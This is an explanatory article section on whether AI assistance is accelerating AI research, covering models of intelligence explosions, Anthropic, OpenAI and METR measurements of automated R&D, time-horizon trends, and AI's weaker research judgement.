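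### Waiting for models to train

Even very fast AI researchers may have to wait months for the next model to finish training. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to develop, capabilities can't become infinite in finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. For that to happen, the time per generation would have to shrink towards zero.

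Companies could shorten training by giving up some of the gain in capability. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a company uses a 30-fold improvement in training efficiency to cut the length of a training run to a third while increasing effective compute tenfold. Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it, for example by giving it better tools and instructions.

Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time in a variant of their simulation, where training time had to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. If progress would otherwise have doubled in speed after five doublings of software, it now took six. The main results changed by no more than two percentage points. Training time therefore seems to delay an explosion rather than prevent one, at least while efficiency gains are large enough to allow shorter runs.

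### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

All these calculations convert AI progress into a number of researchers, so they are open to Tadepalli's objection that a crowd of students couldn't replace Alec Radford. The two-condition model partly avoids this problem, because in it extra copies can't do tasks beyond the AI's capability.

Within each task, however, Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. A system that writes better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, just like one that writes ordinary code at a lower cost. AI that chose research directions better than any person would also count only as an efficiency gain.

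Davidson and Houlden have to decide how many extra copies a smarter system is worth. They assume that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. When they counted only cheaper models, not smarter ones, their estimate of r was between 1 and 2, before they applied most of their reductions for fixed hardware and for easy gains running out.

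If numbers are a poor substitute for talent, a company with millions of mediocre AI researchers might still depend on a few exceptional people, and would still be constrained by how many it could hire. But once AI surpassed those people, a modest improvement in its judgement could be worth more than a very large number of extra copies. The objection therefore makes rapid acceleration less likely early in automation and more likely later.

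## Has AI assistance sped up AI research so far?

AI systems already do much of the daily work in AI laboratories. This has probably sped up research, but by far less than the most widely quoted figures. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. The public can't check that estimate because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind it.

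### Code, tasks and overall progress

People often confuse the share of code that AI writes with how much AI speeds up particular tasks or research as a whole. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A post then circulated with the false claim that 80% of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents", which State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, Claude's share of the code was over 90% by September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

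None of these figures measures productivity, because AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that AI would less than double engineers' productivity even if it wrote 90% of their code.

Even a large speed-up of one task has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 50 + 5 = 55 hours, so the total speed-up is about 1.8. If the coding took no time at all, the speed-up would be 2. In general, if a task makes up a share f of the work and becomes k times faster, the total speed-up is

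1 / (1 − f + f/k)

This formula assumes that the mix of work stays the same. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined what it would mean if a researcher at Anthropic produced eight times as much code. If each line of code needs a fixed amount of other work, someone who used to spend half the day coding can't usefully produce more than twice as much. An eightfold rise would then mean that most of the extra code was useless, and Kwa mentions that researchers may write some of it because they enjoy it. But researchers may be able to replace some other work with code, for instance by testing ten variants of a method instead of thinking hard about which to test. If coding and other work have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, eight times as much code makes a researcher √8 (about 2.8) times as productive.

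### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure how much of the company's research is done by AI, rather than how much code AI writes. It estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from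 high-level instructions and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none of it reached AL5.

The rise since February is large, but a company's model may overestimate its own contribution. The figure also doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If Claude had removed all the human time from 26% of the work and changed nothing else, researchers would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as productive. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

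OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming work over many steps. Until June 2026, the agents ran for less total time than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

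Running time is a poor measure of how much the agents achieve. They would have roughly doubled OpenAI's research labour if an hour of agent time were worth a third of a researcher's hour, and added 31% if it were worth a tenth. OpenAI also found that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had more chips by then.

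Some tasks other than coding have clearly become easier. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. But people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI believes agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but gives no figure for the overall effect. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

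### An outside estimate of overall progress

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

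The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look too fast. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

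METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. METR thinks other factors mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

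Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Its public wording was also more cautious than its private figures. The company's August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a twofold speed-up as a warning threshold. METR considered it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold in July.

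Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns the compute that researchers use for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which

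software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples research compute, software progress becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. After allowing for this growth in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

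The distinction between the gain from labour and the gain from chips matters for predicting what happens when the supply of chips stops growing, because only the gain from labour would then remain. This is true even if Anthropic bought the chips because of AI, in which case one could say that AI caused the whole gain.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling research labour, because progress also depends on chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if better algorithms and larger training runs each contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If algorithms contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took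 no part in the assessment.)

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the desired gain in algorithms. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold gain, which would require labour to become four to nine times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. The human staff is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore thinks that, after several months of faster progress, AI may now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. In Jones's equation, if this speedup stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually return to its old rate.

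Other estimates of the speed-up needed to double overall progress vary widely:

| Source | Speed-up of research labour needed |
|---|---|
| Kwa | about 3.5-fold |
| Redwood Research | about 5-fold |
| AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it | about 8-fold |
| Cotra, after months of faster progress | about 10-fold |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | about 40-fold |

The last figure comes from Anthropic, which put the speed-up it observed at fourfold and said that doubling progress would take one about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40-fold speed-up would do much more than double progress.

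Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which fits the tenfold estimate well, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects.

### Does a straight trend line mean AI has no effect?

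Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own research, though AI is automating some parts of it with people still involved. AI writes most of Google's code, yet the company's index of model capability rose in a nearly straight line until the newest model.

That line could mean that AI has had little effect on research, or that its help has only offset the growing difficulty of research. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and algorithmic efficiency has doubled every year because the research staff has also doubled every year. The laboratory then stops hiring. If AI doesn't help, efficiency roughly triples over the next three years, and the line on a logarithmic chart bends downwards. If AI doubles each researcher's productivity every year, efficiency rises eightfold and the line stays straight, even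 though each researcher now does the work of eight. The line would be the same if AI didn't help and the laboratory had kept doubling its staff every year.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing how fast Google's staff and chips grew. If both grew at the usual rate, that growth should already have offset the rising difficulty of research, and substantial help from AI should have bent the line upwards. A straight line would then suggest that AI helped little, unless difficulty had begun to rise faster than before. If hiring or chip purchases slowed, a straight line would suggest that AI made up the difference. A single model above the line is not enough evidence that AI helped, since a larger training run or a new method could produce the same jump.

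The writer Ramez Naam also thinks better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to be self-sustaining.

Naam, writing in September before METR's assessment, saw no signs of acceleration. A doubled pace at Anthropic would count against that observation, but it wouldn't refute the estimate of the feedback, because AI could make research twice as fast without making it accelerate indefinitely.

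### Why did METR's trend get faster?

METR's time horizon is a public trend that did speed up. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, so its recent growth is about 1.5 times as fast.

AI assistance is unlikely to be the main cause of the shorter doubling time, because most of the drop came too early. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Anthropic estimates that Claude still led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026. Reinforcement learning, which developers scaled up rapidly from 2024, fits the timing better.

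The way METR measures difficulty may also explain part of the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. The best models therefore crossed much of this easier range after 2023, which would make the recent trend look faster than the underlying progress. This effect can't explain continued fast growth beyond 30 minutes.

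Errors in the human completion times matter less. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, far too little to turn 131 days into 196. METR may also have recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

A combined trend can also speed up without any company doing so. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives revenue as an example. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The trend across the best models could speed up in the same way if the lead passes to a company that was already improving faster.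 Higher revenue also pays for more chips, which could speed up progress even if AI did none of the research.

Time horizons should in principle show whether progress sped up again after October 2025, as METR found at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve, which implies a doubling every two months. But the estimate for Opus 4.6 is imprecise because METR had very few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers anything from hardly any improvement over Opus 4.5 to almost four doublings.

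METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving quickly but becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Does progress in mathematics carry over?

The strongest evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a full year was four. Mathematicians had tried for decades to solve many of these problems, so in this field AI has more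 than made up for ideas getting harder to find.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast partly for this reason. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, he had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, who worked on the chess and computer vision estimates of r, expects progress to take longer. In a debate that Patel hosted in November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median forecast for full automation was 2040.

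Patel's inference is weakest where AI research depends on experiments. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step in a language such as Lean, so a mathematician with a thousand AI assistants can test a thousand arguments, waiting only for the assistants' own computing time. But to find out which of a thousand promising changes to a model work, an AI researcher has to train models, and some changes show their full benefit only at large scale.

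Quick checking also helps AI learn the skill. Developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can score the answer, which includes mathematics and much of coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

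Parts of AI research resemble mathematics in this respect. A program can measure whether new code runs faster on a chip, or whether a small model reaches a target with less computation. AI can also check other people's findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Rapid progress in mathematics is a good reason to expect AI to take over work like this, but a weaker reason to expect overall progress to speed up as much.

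### Can AI choose what to work on?

Deciding which experiments are worth running matters more when chips are scarce, and AI seems weaker at this than at carrying out the experiments. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

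Baig, Joren and Benton tested a similar skill in *TASTE* (August 2026) by having models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, they scored around chance. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the apparent decline may be noise. The gap between the best model and people is more than three times the standard error, so it is less likely to be noise.

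Anthropic's results look better for AI, but they concern smaller decisions. Its researchers took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the person's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is easier to learn than choosing the project, because people usually see the result within hours. Research consists largely of such steps, so improvement here could save people a lot of time even before AI can set a research agenda.

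If judgement stays with people and takes 20% of researchers' time, research labour can become at most five times as productive, however fast AI does the rest. Cotra's tenfold estimate would then require AI to speed up judgement too, or judgement to take less than a tenth of researchers' original working time.

### Tracking automation task by task

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Most of it comes from what companies choose to release. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of tasks that would make such releases easier to compare. It borrows the approach of O\*NET, a long-established system for classifying all kinds of work, and divides AI research and development into six phases:

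| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training, evaluation, hardware and serving models |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

OpenAI has sorted its coding agents' output into the categories on this list. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and experiment monitoring, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

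The amount of text that agents produce is a poor measure of their importance, because a program may run to thousands of lines while a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence. A more useful measure would be how many hours people still spend on each task, and how that changes as AI takes over more of it. Epoch AI's automation levels, which Anthropic used for its 26% estimate, could be reported alongside those hours. If AI wrote ten times as much code while people spent as long as ever deciding what to build, the figures would show that those decisions were the remaining limit.
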